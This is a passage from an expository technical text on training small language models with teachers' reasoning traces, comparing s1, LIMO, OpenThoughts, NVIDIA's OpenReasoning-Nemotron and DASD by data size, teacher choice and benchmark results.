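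Training on traces from QwQ-32B, Alibaba's finished reasoning model, gave still higher scores of 67.5% and 61.0%. QwQ-32B itself scored slightly lower than R1 on both exams in the same paper's tests, so a teacher's own score doesn't reliably predict how well a student trained on its traces will do. With the same questions and base model, changing the teacher moved the student's score by 10 points on one exam and 14 on the other.

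Neither teacher was available when Alibaba published the base in September 2024. A developer that tested the base at release with the best traces of the time would have underestimated what the same procedure could achieve a few months later.

### LIMO and its hypothesis

Ye and colleagues, who got a similar result, hypothesize that a small number of well-chosen demonstrations is enough to bring out sophisticated reasoning when pretraining has already given a model the knowledge a subject requires. They call this the *LIMO* hypothesis, for "less is more." On this view, the number of examples needed depends on how complete the base model's knowledge is and how clearly the examples show a model using it at length, not on how difficult the task is. Zitong Yang, who co-wrote s1, also treats pretraining as the foundation of capability in *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026).

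The LIMO team filtered its examples even more strictly than the s1 team. Starting from tens of millions of mathematics problems, it removed any that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct could solve within four attempts. DeepSeek's 32B distilled student, a strong reasoning model, then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and the team kept the 2,125 problems that the model solved one to three times.

QwQ-32B, R1 and R1's 32B distilled student generated several solutions to each problem. The group scored each trace on its length (30% of the weight) and on how often it used checking words such as "verify" (20%), tentative words such as "perhaps" (25%) and connectives such as "therefore" (25%). They kept the best trace for each problem and trained on the 800 top-scoring problem-trace pairs for 15 passes.

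These details belong to the second version, from July 2025. The first version, from February, used 817 examples and scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH-500. According to the project's GitHub page (GAIR-NLP, *LIMO*, 2025), this version also scored 44.6% on the newer AIME 2025 problems. The second version reached 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 95.6% on MATH-500.

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average of ten tests |
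|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| NuminaMath, conventional solutions | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 | 32.3 |
| OpenThoughts-114k, R1's traces | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 | 58.3 |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 70.7 | 78.1 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 45.8 points across diverse benchmarks. That is LIMO's average lead over the student trained on NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems with ordinary worked solutions. Training on NuminaMath made the base model considerably worse. LIMO's average gain over the base model before fine-tuning is 28.2 points, which is still large.

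The comparison with NuminaMath also changes both the number of examples and the kind of solution. OpenThoughts-114k is a fairer comparison because its solutions are R1's traces, and LIMO still beat it by 13 points on AIME. But the student trained on OpenThoughts-114k scored lower than its own base model on four of the ten tests, though on one of them by only 0.1 points. On elementary mathematics, it fell from 56.7% to 39.0%. R1's traces seem unlikely to have made the model worse at elementary mathematics, so something about that training run or the marking may have lowered its scores.

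LIMO's GPQA score also warrants some caution. The model was trained only on mathematics, yet it scored 70.7%, 7 points above s1.1 and nearly level with R1. That score comes from one attempt per question. Wu and colleagues trained two student models from the same base model on about as many examples, and they scored 62.6% and 63.6% on GPQA Diamond.

The best direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from an older model. Ye and colleagues used the same 800 examples to train Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture but saw less mathematics and code in pretraining. It reached only 9.2% on AIME 2024 and 65.2% on MATH-500, so the same training helped far less on a model one generation older. This supports the view that pretraining matters, but newer pretraining differs in more than the knowledge it supplies, and it may also teach a model habits for working through problems.

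A later paper, *LIMI* (2025), extended the claim to agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job over many steps. Its model, trained on 78 examples, scored 73.5% on such tasks, while a model trained on 10,000 examples from another dataset scored 47.8%.

### Where more data kept helping

"Less is more" can mean that a few examples produce a large improvement, or that extra examples add nothing. The experiments support the first claim much better than the second.

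To test the effect of dataset size in LIMO, Ye and colleagues ranked all 2,125 problems by the quality of their best trace and trained on larger and larger portions from the top. With 400 examples, the student scored 57.5% on AIME 2024, 41 points above the base. It scored 63.3% with 800, 64.2% with 1,200, and 69.6% with 2,000. Ye and colleagues describe this as an early plateau, which fits the small gain from 800 to 1,200. But the student gained another 5 points from the last 800 examples, which had the lowest quality scores of the 2,000. AIME 2024 has so few problems that a 5-point gain could be noise, but the 12-point rise from 400 to 2,000 examples is harder to dismiss.

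*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) directly compared the effects of careful selection and quantity. The researchers chose about 1,000 examples for their similarity to the hard test questions, an advantage that no legitimate training set would have. A student model trained on these examples scored 33.6% on those questions, while one trained on 1,000 random examples scored 28.4%. Doubling the number of examples from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the score by 7 points, more than the gain of about 5 points from selection.

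A small dataset can still provide a lot of training. LIMO was trained for 15 passes over 800 examples, or 12,000 presentations, and s1 for five passes over 1,000 examples, or 5,000 presentations. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) held the number of training updates fixed and found that repeating a small set many times worked substantially better than going through a larger set fewer times. The paper only partly explains why, but the result suggests that part of the success of s1 and LIMO came from repetition. It also means that a large dataset can look worse than it is if the student sees each example only once.

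*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) shows theoretically that training on a selected subset can give lower error than training on all the data, depending on the data's quantity and quality. Its experiments used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, so they offer only indirect support for conclusions about reasoning traces.

A thousand traces fall short most clearly with small models. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of several sizes on the same 800 examples, the 72B model scored 68.3% on AIME 2024 and the 3B model scored only 2.5%. Engineers at Red Hat (2025) also found that LIMO's data helped a 32B Qwen model but did little for smaller ones. For small models, *LIMR* (2025) instead recommends RL on a small set of selected problems.

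Yet small models can learn to reason from traces if they get enough of them. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, half the size of the 3B model, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 after training on 800,000 examples. Its base specialised in mathematics, which gave it an advantage, but the difference is so large that the amount of data probably contributed too. The hypothesis that a base with more knowledge needs fewer demonstrations may still be right. It would then imply that retrofitting a weaker base takes more data, without setting a limit on how well that base can learn to reason.

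The source of the traces can matter as much as the number. Red Hat also had Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, search for its own solutions to LIMO's problems, then trained it on a dataset built from those solutions with added backtracking. The model solved fewer AIME 2024 problems afterward. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model on teachers' traces for the s1K questions, its score rose from 17.9% to 42.9% with R1's traces and to 50.6% with QwQ-32B's. This also shows that training on a thousand traces works outside the Qwen family, at least when the base model is already strong at math.

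A model already trained on a large set of reasoning traces can still gain from a small one. Wu and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 32B distilled student on QwQ-32B's traces for the 1,000 s1K questions, which raised its AIME 2025 score from 53.5% to 73.2%. When they kept only the 237 hardest questions that QwQ-32B had answered correctly, the student scored 72.3%. Adding several different solutions to each of those questions, for 965 examples in all, raised the score to 77.3%.

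The s1 and LIMO results show that an individual can afford a useful retrofit if the base model is strong and someone has published suitable traces. They don't show the upper limit of what this training can achieve. *OpenThoughts* (2025) used more than a million traces, and its 7B student beat DeepSeek's by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests.

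## OpenThoughts and OpenReasoning-Nemotron: a million traces and more

While the s1 and LIMO teams were finding out how few traces a retrofit needs, OpenThoughts was working out what a large training set should contain. The project, a collaboration between Stanford, the University of Washington, Bespoke Labs and more than a dozen other institutions, publishes datasets of reasoning traces so that anyone can repeat or extend the training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) dates its launch to January 2025. Its first dataset, OpenThoughts-114k, is the one Ye and colleagues compared with LIMO. Its second had about a million examples, and a 32B student trained on it matched DeepSeek's on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

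For the third dataset, the team tested each design choice separately, in more than 1,000 controlled experiments. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of *OpenThoughts*, reports the results.

### Testing one step at a time

Each experiment changed one step in how the data was made. The team produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged the student's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They carried the best option, or one nearly as good that was easier to scale up, into the next experiment. R1 wrote the traces, for roughly $300 per dataset, until the team compared teachers.

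Choosing data by so many comparisons can favour data that happens to suit the eight tests. The team therefore did not use four other tests, including AIME 2025 and a newer range of LiveCodeBench problems, until the experiments were over. It also discarded any training question that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test question or closely resembled one. In a trial with 3,092 copied or reworded test questions, this filter missed 12.

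The table gives one example from each step. Each score is a student's average over the eight tests after training on data from a single subject.

| Step | Subject | Option | Score | Alternative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question source | Code | Code-golf puzzles | 38.8 | Database queries | 21.6 |
| Mixing sources | Code | Best 2 sources | 41.3 | Best 16 sources | 36.4 |
| Filtering questions | Mathematics | Longest model answers | 41.9 | Random choice | 35.2 |
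| Answers per question | Science | 16 | 36.2 | 1 | 35.0 |
| Filtering answers | Mathematics | Judged correct by a model | 40.0 | Random choice | 41.6 |
| Teacher | Mathematics | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | R1 | 40.6 |

Most of these averages have a standard error of about half a point. That error comes from testing the same student model repeatedly and doesn't include variation between training runs, so differences of about a point mean little.

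The source of the questions mattered most. The team tried 27 sources for code, 21 for mathematics and 14 for science. The best and worst code sources differed by 17 points, even though R1 answered all the questions. Whether people or models had written the questions made no consistent difference. The best mathematics source was written by models, and a collection of human-written competition problems came within a point of it.

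Mixing questions from more sources usually lowered the score. Two sources worked best for code and science. For mathematics, a single source scored 37.6, compared with 33.8 for a mixture of 16. The extra variety apparently didn't make up for the weaker questions.

The next step was to choose questions within each source. For code, the team had OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest, which raised the average from 39.7 with random choice to 43.0. For mathematics and science, it had a model answer each question and kept the questions with the longest answers. Both methods select for difficulty, as the s1 and LIMO teams had done. The ratings were informative, since R1 solved more than 75% of the mathematics questions rated easiest and less than 57% of those rated hardest. But the choice of model can greatly affect the result. Selecting mathematics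 questions by the length of GPT-4.1-mini's answers gave the 41.9 in the table, while using GPT-4o-mini's answers gave 6.8, which is so low that something else probably went wrong in that run.

### Sixteen answers, right or wrong

A teacher can write many different traces for the same question. The team compared 1, 4 and 16 answers per question while holding the total at 31,600 examples, so the students with 16 answers per question saw only about 2,000 questions, yet they did about as well as the others. In mathematics, one answer per question scored slightly higher than 16 (41.7 against 40.1). In code and science, 16 answers matched or slightly beat one.

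This result made a larger dataset practical, because good questions are scarce but a teacher model can always generate more answers to them. The final dataset, OpenThoughts3-1.2M, has only about 75,000 questions, each with 16 answers. Wu and colleagues' student model had also improved when trained on several solutions per question, on a much smaller scale.

The team then tested whether removing bad answers helped. It generated 63,200 answers per subject, applied a filter, and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. Keeping only the answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct gave a lower average score than choosing answers at random in mathematics and science, and a slightly higher one in code (40.7 against 39.8). No filter clearly beat training on all 63,200 answers, so the team, unlike DeepSeek, did not filter the answers in its final dataset.

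Correctness may still matter despite this result. GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge of hard problems and may have thrown out good traces along with bad ones. The effect may also depend on the student. Training on a checked version of the team's first dataset, rather than an unchecked one, lowered a 7B student's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32B student's from 62.1 to 64.5. The difficulty of the questions probably matters too. *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, found that wrong answers to easy questions harmed its student, while wrong answers to hard questions did not and may even have helped. The OpenThoughts team had already removed most of the easy questions before it tested answer filters.

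### Why QwQ-32B taught better than R1

The last experiments compared R1, QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus as teachers. QwQ-32B was the best in all three subjects, although R1 itself scores 9 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 22 points higher on JEEBench, a set of questions from India's engineering entrance exam. Phi-4-reasoning-plus came last by a wide margin, partly because it often leaves out the tags that mark a block of code, and the scoring program counts untagged code as wrong.

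Calling QwQ-32B a "weaker teacher" than R1 overstates the difference between them. Across all 12 of the team's tests, R1 averaged 65.3 and QwQ-32B 64.2, and QwQ-32B scored higher on AIME and LiveCodeBench. QwQ-32B's advantage as a teacher is also hard to measure. For code, the paper reports two averages for R1's student, 42.3 and 38.0, so QwQ-32B's student leads by either 2 points or 6. The clearest gain came from training on mathematics, after which QwQ-32B's student averaged 71.6 on mathematics tests and R1's averaged 62.5.

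Traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave worse results than traces from R1 or Gemini. When the team had Claude write new traces for the s1K questions, the student trained on them scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, while the s1 team's two students trained on the same questions each scored 56.7%.

A larger comparison also found that a teacher's own scores are a poor guide to how well it teaches. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teachers each answer the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then used each teacher's traces to train five students that had previously only been pretrained. They repeated the whole procedure three times and averaged the results over four mathematics tests.

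| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen2.5-7B student | Qwen3-14B student | Llama-3.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 50.0 | 77.2 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 45.0 | 71.8 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 47.3 | 77.1 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 40.7 | 66.7 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 51.8 | 76.8 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 52.0 | 77.4 | 27.1 |

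For Qwen2.5-7B, QwQ-32B was again a better teacher than R1, by almost 5 points. For the stronger Qwen3-14B and for Llama-3.1-8B, the two teachers were about equal. For all three students, a 4B teacher gave better results than a 235B teacher from the same family.

To explain this, Yang and colleagues measured how well a trace suits a particular student, using two numbers for each token. The first is its surprisal, −log p, which is the same quantity that the SFT loss adds up. The second is its rank among all the tokens the student might write next, where 1 is the most probable. Dividing the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals gives the rank-surprisal ratio:

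ratio = Σ rank(token) / Σ −log p(token)

In the invented trace from the first section, the student gave "Wait" a probability of 0.02, a surprisal of 3.91. If "Wait" was its third most probable token, the ratio is 3 / 3.91, or 0.77. If 39 other tokens were more probable, the ratio is 40 / 3.91, or 10.2. When a whole trace has a low ratio, the student would rarely have written it and so can learn from it, but each step was already among the student's more probable continuations.

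Across the 11 teachers, lower ratios went with better students, and the average rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.86. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was 2.89 for traces from the small Qwen3-8B, 3.00 for R1's, and 3.83 for those from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The students' scores fell in that order. This supports the idea that R1's traces are harder for a small Qwen model to learn from, but other differences between the teachers could also explain the correlation.

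The ranking of teachers also depends on the conditions. Su and colleagues compared three teachers on questions from OpenThoughts3 and found that R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, was the best and QwQ-32B the weakest. Their student model was Qwen3-8B-Base, which is newer than the one in the OpenThoughts experiments.

A student can beat its teacher on a narrow task. Guha and colleagues had R1 classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, and it was right 73.9% of the time. They collected five R1 answers for each of 2,000 opinions, kept the traces whose answers matched the majority, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them without expert labels. Qwen's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 81.9%. The majority vote probably removed many of R1's mistakes before training. Huang and colleagues' warning that a distilled model cannot surpass its teacher therefore does not always hold.

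### From a hundred thousand examples to a million

OpenThoughts3-1.2M contains 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. Generating the traces with QwQ-32B took 22,000 chip-hours on H100s, and one training run took 25,000 chip-hours on older A100s. At $2 per chip-hour for both, the total is about $94,000, compared with $14 for the final s1 run. The dataset is public, so anyone who repeats the work can avoid the roughly $44,000 cost of generating the traces.

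The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on samples of different sizes. The final student, trained on the full set, is called OpenThinker3-7B.

| Test | No traces | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH-500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, May 2023 to May 2024 | 36.2 | 43.7 | 64.5 |

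The first 100,000 examples added 33 points on AIME 2025, and the next 1.1 million added 12. The gain per example fell steeply, but using twelve times as much data still improved competition mathematics substantially and code even more. MATH-500 scores had almost stopped rising because there was little left to gain. GPQA Diamond rose by less than 3 points over the same range, perhaps because science questions depend more on stored knowledge. Without any traces, the model scored 24.6% on that test, no better than guessing, so some of its initial improvement may come from learning to give answers the scoring program could read.

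Guha and colleagues give a more detailed curve for the same range of LiveCodeBench problems:

| Examples | Score |
|---|---|
| 316 | 19.7 |
| 1,000 | 22.4 |
| 3,160 | 32.6 |
| 10,000 | 40.0 |
| 31,600 | 46.1 |
| 100,000 | 43.5 |
| 316,000 | 48.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 55.4 |

With 3,160 examples or fewer, the student did worse than the model it started from. That fits the finding that LIMO's 800 examples did little for small models. The dip at 100,000 came entirely from easy problems, while scores on medium and hard ones kept improving. The curve's direction is clear, but its exact shape is uncertain. Its last score is 9 points lower than the 64.5 reported for the full dataset, and the extra 200,000 examples seem unlikely to account for the whole gap.

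The data also improved a Llama model. Training on 100,000 examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 43.2% to 83.8% on MATH-500 and by 32 points, to 37.0%, on AIME 2024. It gained more than the Qwen model on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, where it had started lower, but finished 17 points behind it on AIME 2024.

### How large was OpenThinker3-7B's lead?

The team reports that OpenThinker3-7B scored 53% on AIME 2025, 51% on LiveCodeBench problems from June 2024 to January 2025, and 54% on GPQA Diamond, beating DeepSeek's 7B student by 15.3, 17.2 and 20.5 points. Subtracting those leads from the unrounded scores gives DeepSeek's student 38.0%, 34.5% and 33.2%. The 33.2% on GPQA Diamond is far below the 49.1% that DeepSeek published for the same model on the same 198 questions.

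| Test | OpenThinker3-7B | DeepSeek's student, OpenThoughts' measurement | Lead | DeepSeek's student, DeepSeek's measurement | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.0 | 51.3 | 17.7 | 55.5 | 13.5 |
| MATH-500 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 2.0 | 92.8 | −2.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.7 | 33.2 | 20.5 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 51.7 | 34.5 | 17.2 | 37.6 | 14.1 |

(The table uses AIME 2024 because DeepSeek reported that exam for its students. DeepSeek's LiveCodeBench range starts two months later, in August 2024.)

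Using DeepSeek's baseline reduces the GPQA lead by about three quarters. An appendix to the OpenThoughts paper supports this higher baseline, giving DeepSeek's student an average of 48.8% on GPQA Diamond over 43 runs. The 33.2% in the main results therefore probably came from a fault in one test set-up, and the true lead on this test is probably about 5 points.

Small details of an evaluation set-up can have effects this large. A program finds the final answer in a long response, and different programs recognize different formats. For one student trained on a filtered version of the first OpenThoughts dataset, changing only this program raised the MATH-500 score from 55.0% to 82.2%. The team also found that removing the standing instruction that tells one of NVIDIA's 8B reasoning models to reason lowered its GPQA Diamond score from 55.9% to 23.2% but raised its AIME 2024 score from 61.3%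 to 70.0%.

The leads in AIME and coding are more reliable. NVIDIA's *OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-32B* model card reports a third LiveCodeBench measurement for DeepSeek's student, 38.0% over 64 runs, which is close to the other two. Replacing the GPQA baseline only reduces OpenThinker3-7B's average lead across all 12 tests from 12.4 points to about 11.

Comparing OpenThinker3-7B's score from one laboratory with its rival's from another is imprecise, since a different set-up might have raised both. The two students also started from different models, because DeepSeek used the mathematics specialist Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For a fairer test of the data, the OpenThoughts team trained the same base model on two other public datasets, of 1 million and 1.4 million examples, and tested the students in the same way. Those students averaged 47.3 and 42.1 over the 12 tests, compared with 55.3 for OpenThinker3-7B,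 so the choice of questions and teacher made a large difference even among datasets of similar size.

### OpenReasoning-Nemotron

About a month after OpenThinker3-7B, on 16 July 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA released four more students built on Qwen2.5 models. NVIDIA's *OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B* model card says that R1-0528 wrote 5 million responses to questions in mathematics, code and science, most of them from datasets NVIDIA had already published. NVIDIA added some existing data on following instructions and using tools. It used only SFT, and trained the students to write up to 64,000 tokens per response. (Yan and colleagues give the size of the dataset as 30 million examples, but NVIDIA's own figure is 5 million.)

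| Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench, August 2024 to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.5 | 45.6 | 31.6 | 28.6 |
| 7B | 84.7 | 78.2 | 61.1 | 63.3 |
| 14B | 87.8 | 82.0 | 71.6 | 67.8 |
| 32B | 89.2 | 84.0 | 73.1 | 70.2 |

NVIDIA's 1.5B student has the same AIME 2024 score as DeepSeek's 7B student from six months earlier. Its score is nearly double that of DeepSeek's 1.5B student, even though only the DeepSeek student started from a math-specialized model. On GPQA, however, NVIDIA's 1.5B student scores only about 7 points above guessing.

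The 7B student scored 25 points higher than OpenThinker3-7B on AIME 2025. It learned from a newer teacher and about four times as many examples, and it could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer in testing, about twice OpenThinker3-7B's limit. NVIDIA didn't test these differences separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

Using more computation when answering raised the scores again. NVIDIA's *OpenReasoning* documentation describes GenSelect, in which the model writes many solutions to a problem, then reads them and selects the best. On the February 2025 round of HMMT, a high-school mathematics competition, this raised the 32B student's score from 73.8% to 96.7%, while taking the most common of 64 answers gave 86.7%. Unlike voting, GenSelect also works on programs, and it added 5 points on LiveCodeBench even though NVIDIA had trained the students to select only among mathematics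 solutions. According to NVIDIA, the 32B student with GenSelect beat OpenAI's closed model o3, at its high setting, on mathematics and coding tests. Each GenSelect answer draws on many attempts, so it takes many times more computation than a single attempt.

### DASD: more from fewer examples

In January 2026, Yan and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud tried to choose traces that would teach the student more, rather than add more examples. Their method, distribution-aligned sequence distillation (DASD), used about 448,000 examples, less than a tenth of NVIDIA's total. The teacher was OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small instruction-tuned model from Alibaba's next generation.

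In the first part of its method, DASD trains on 105,000 low-temperature examples and then on 330,000 high-temperature ones. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At a low temperature the teacher mostly writes its most probable text, which is consistent and easy to learn, while at a higher one its traces are more varied and include approaches it would otherwise rarely take.

The second part selects among the teacher's responses. Yan and colleagues compare the probabilities that the teacher and the untrained student give to each sentence, and prefer responses with many sentences that have a high probability under the teacher and a low one under the student. They found that such sentences were more common in a trained student's correct answers than in its wrong ones. Like the rank-surprisal ratio, this method favours text that is new to the student, but it uses the teacher's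 confidence instead of the student's ranking of the alternatives.

The last part deals with exposure bias by training the student on text it partly wrote. The trained student attempts some of the training questions again. When an attempt runs much longer than the teacher's solution, the program cuts it off at a random point in its second half, and the teacher finishes it. The student then trains on about 12,700 of these joint solutions.

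| Stage | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench, February to May 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47.4 | 35.1 | 62.5 |
| After low-temperature examples | 74.0 | 50.6 | 67.7 |
| After high-temperature examples | 83.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| After joint solutions | 83.3 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

DASD's finished 4B model scores 5 points higher on AIME 2025 than NVIDIA's 7B student and about the same as NVIDIA's 32B student. Much of that performance comes from its base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which already solved 47.4% of AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base of NVIDIA's 7B student, solved 8.0%. The tests also allowed up to 102,400 tokens per AIME answer. DASD's final scores therefore can't show that 448,000 well-chosen examples work better than 5 million ordinary ones.

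The experiments on individual parts of the method are more informative because they start from the same base. Training on 50,000 randomly chosen mathematics examples, sampled at low temperature and without any of the new techniques, raised the AIME 2025 score to 71.9%, about two thirds of DASD's total gain. With 100,000 high-temperature examples, the student reached 78.9%. Replacing half of those with low-temperature examples and training on them first raised the score to 81.3%. With 50,000 high-temperature examples, selecting responses by the difference in probabilities instead of randomly raised the score from 76.1% to 79.2%, a slightly larger gain than from doubling the amount of randomly chosen data. Both techniques save data, but the gain from each is worth less than one AIME problem.

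DASD also complicates the advice on choosing a teacher. Of the 11 teachers that Yang, Lai and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-120b was among the worst for every student, including a pretrained-only 4B model from the same Qwen3 family. Yet training on its traces produced the best 4B model in Yan and colleagues' comparison. Starting from an instruction-tuned model and using a much larger set of selected traces was evidently enough to make up for the poor match between teacher and student.

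### The record of the Qwen2.5 models

Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models in September 2024 and hasn't changed their weights since, so the students trained from them show how much other developers could add through distillation alone. The table lists the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models as a starting point, followed by the students that scored substantially higher on AIME.

| Date | Model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
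|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 0 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 | 16.3 |
| January 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1 | 800,000 | 55.5 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| June 2025 | OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 51.7 |
| July 2025 | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | R1-0528 | 5 million | 84.7 | 78.2 | 61.1 | 63.3 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 0 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 49.0 | – |
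| January 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 53.5 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| July 2025 | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | R1-0528 | 5 million | 89.2 | 84.0 | 73.1 | 70.2 |

The students' scores come from their developers, except for the AIME 2025 scores of DeepSeek's students, which come from Guha and colleagues for the 7B model and from Wu and colleagues for the 32B. The starting scores for the 7B model also come from Guha and colleagues. For the 32B, Wu and colleagues measured the starting AIME scores and Muennighoff and colleagues measured the starting GPQA score. The LiveCodeBench date ranges all begin in mid-2024 but end at different times, and the starting GPQA score for the 7B model is probably too low. None of these differences could explain a rise from 15% to 85% on AIME 2024.

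The OpenThoughts team switched the teacher from R1 to QwQ-32B, used 50% more examples, and kept all 16 answers to each of a small number of hard questions, whether right or wrong. NVIDIA went back to DeepSeek's model as the teacher, in a stronger version, and used four times as many examples. Because the teachers improved and the amount of data grew over the same period, their effects can't be separated using the table.

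Other 2025 work on the 32B model produced scores between those in the last two rows. Wu and colleagues reached 77.3% on AIME 2025 by training DeepSeek's 32B student on 965 more examples. AM-Thinking-v1, also built on Qwen2.5-32B, combined 2.9 million distilled examples with RL and scored 74.4%, according to Yan and colleagues. NVIDIA's student used only SFT and scored higher than both.

Scores were still rising in July 2025. In the six months after DeepSeek's release, the best 7B score rose by 29 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on GPQA, and the best 32B score by 17 and 11. The 32B model now solves nearly 27 of the 30 AIME problems on average, which leaves little room for improvement. More and better traces have cut its lead over the 7B model from 17 points to less than 5 in competition mathematics (AIME 2024), but it still leads by 12 in science (GPQA), almost as much as before.

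The table ends in July 2025 mainly because developers moved on to newer bases, though Qwen2.5-7B was still competitive ten months after its release. NVIDIA's student from that base scored 84.7% on AIME 2024 and 78.2% on AIME 2025. DeepSeek's student from the newer and slightly larger Qwen3-8B, trained on traces from the same teacher, R1-0528, scored 86.0% and 76.3%.

All of these tests consist of self-contained problems with answers that a program can check. The same training barely helped on tasks that require many steps and tool use. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested OpenThinker3-7B on a set of agent benchmarks, and the model scored 0.6% on average.

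## What the student learns from a trace

The contrast between OpenThinker3-7B's mathematics scores and its agent scores raises the question of what a student learns from its teacher's traces. The traces may draw out ability that the base model gained in pretraining but seldom uses, or they may add ability that it lacked. Yang, who co-wrote s1, argues that they draw it out: if 1,000 examples are enough, the model could already reason, and no later training can produce an ability that pretraining never supplied. The answer matters to a developer about to publish weights, because hidden ability is already present and can be found before release, while added ability also depends on teachers that may not exist yet.

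### Wrong answers, random digits and shuffled steps

To find out which parts of a trace matter, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, made altered versions of a set of 4,618 correct mathematical traces by QwQ-32B-Preview and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on each version. They also trained it on an equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers.

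| Training traces | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the released base) | 16.7 | 84.8 | 54.2 |
| Correct and unaltered | 40.0 | 89.2 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 30.0 | 88.6 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0 | 85.6 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| No sentences with words like "wait" | 33.3 | 86.6 | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 81.8 | 56.1 |
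| 67% of steps deleted | 26.7 | 84.2 | 53.5 |
| All steps deleted | 13.3 | 79.2 | 49.5 |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 10.0 | 77.0 | 44.5 |

(The paper gives the base's average as 56.7, but the four scores it lists average 54.2.)

The researchers had a Llama model split each trace into steps wherever the teacher checked its work, backtracked or otherwise changed direction. They then shuffled, deleted or swapped the steps but left the final written solution intact. The student whose traces had all steps deleted was therefore still trained on thousands of correct, detailed solutions, but it did worse than the base model.

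Training on traces with wrong final answers lowered the student's score by 3 points on average, while shuffling the steps lowered it by 10 and swapping them lowered it by 22. The swapped steps all came from correct traces, so most of what they stated was true, but they didn't follow from one another. The student trained on them would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". More than 92% of the answers from a student trained on shuffled steps opened with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider.

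This suggests that students mainly learn how to order their work: when to check a result, when to drop an approach, and how each step builds on the last. The words that mark these moves matter less, since removing them lowered the score by only 3 points. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also attributes the gains to habits, in particular trying several approaches and keeping track of one's own thinking. The damage from disordered steps also shows on MATH-500, where both the shuffled and swapped versions left the student scoring below its base model, so the evidence doesn't rest only on small AIME differences, which mean little.

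A student can learn from traces with many wrong digits because the right digit can still be more common than any wrong one. If 70% of the digits are replaced with random ones from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears in a given place 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the rest), and each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. When all the digits are random, the right one has no advantage and the average score falls to 2.7%, so the content of a trace does matter.

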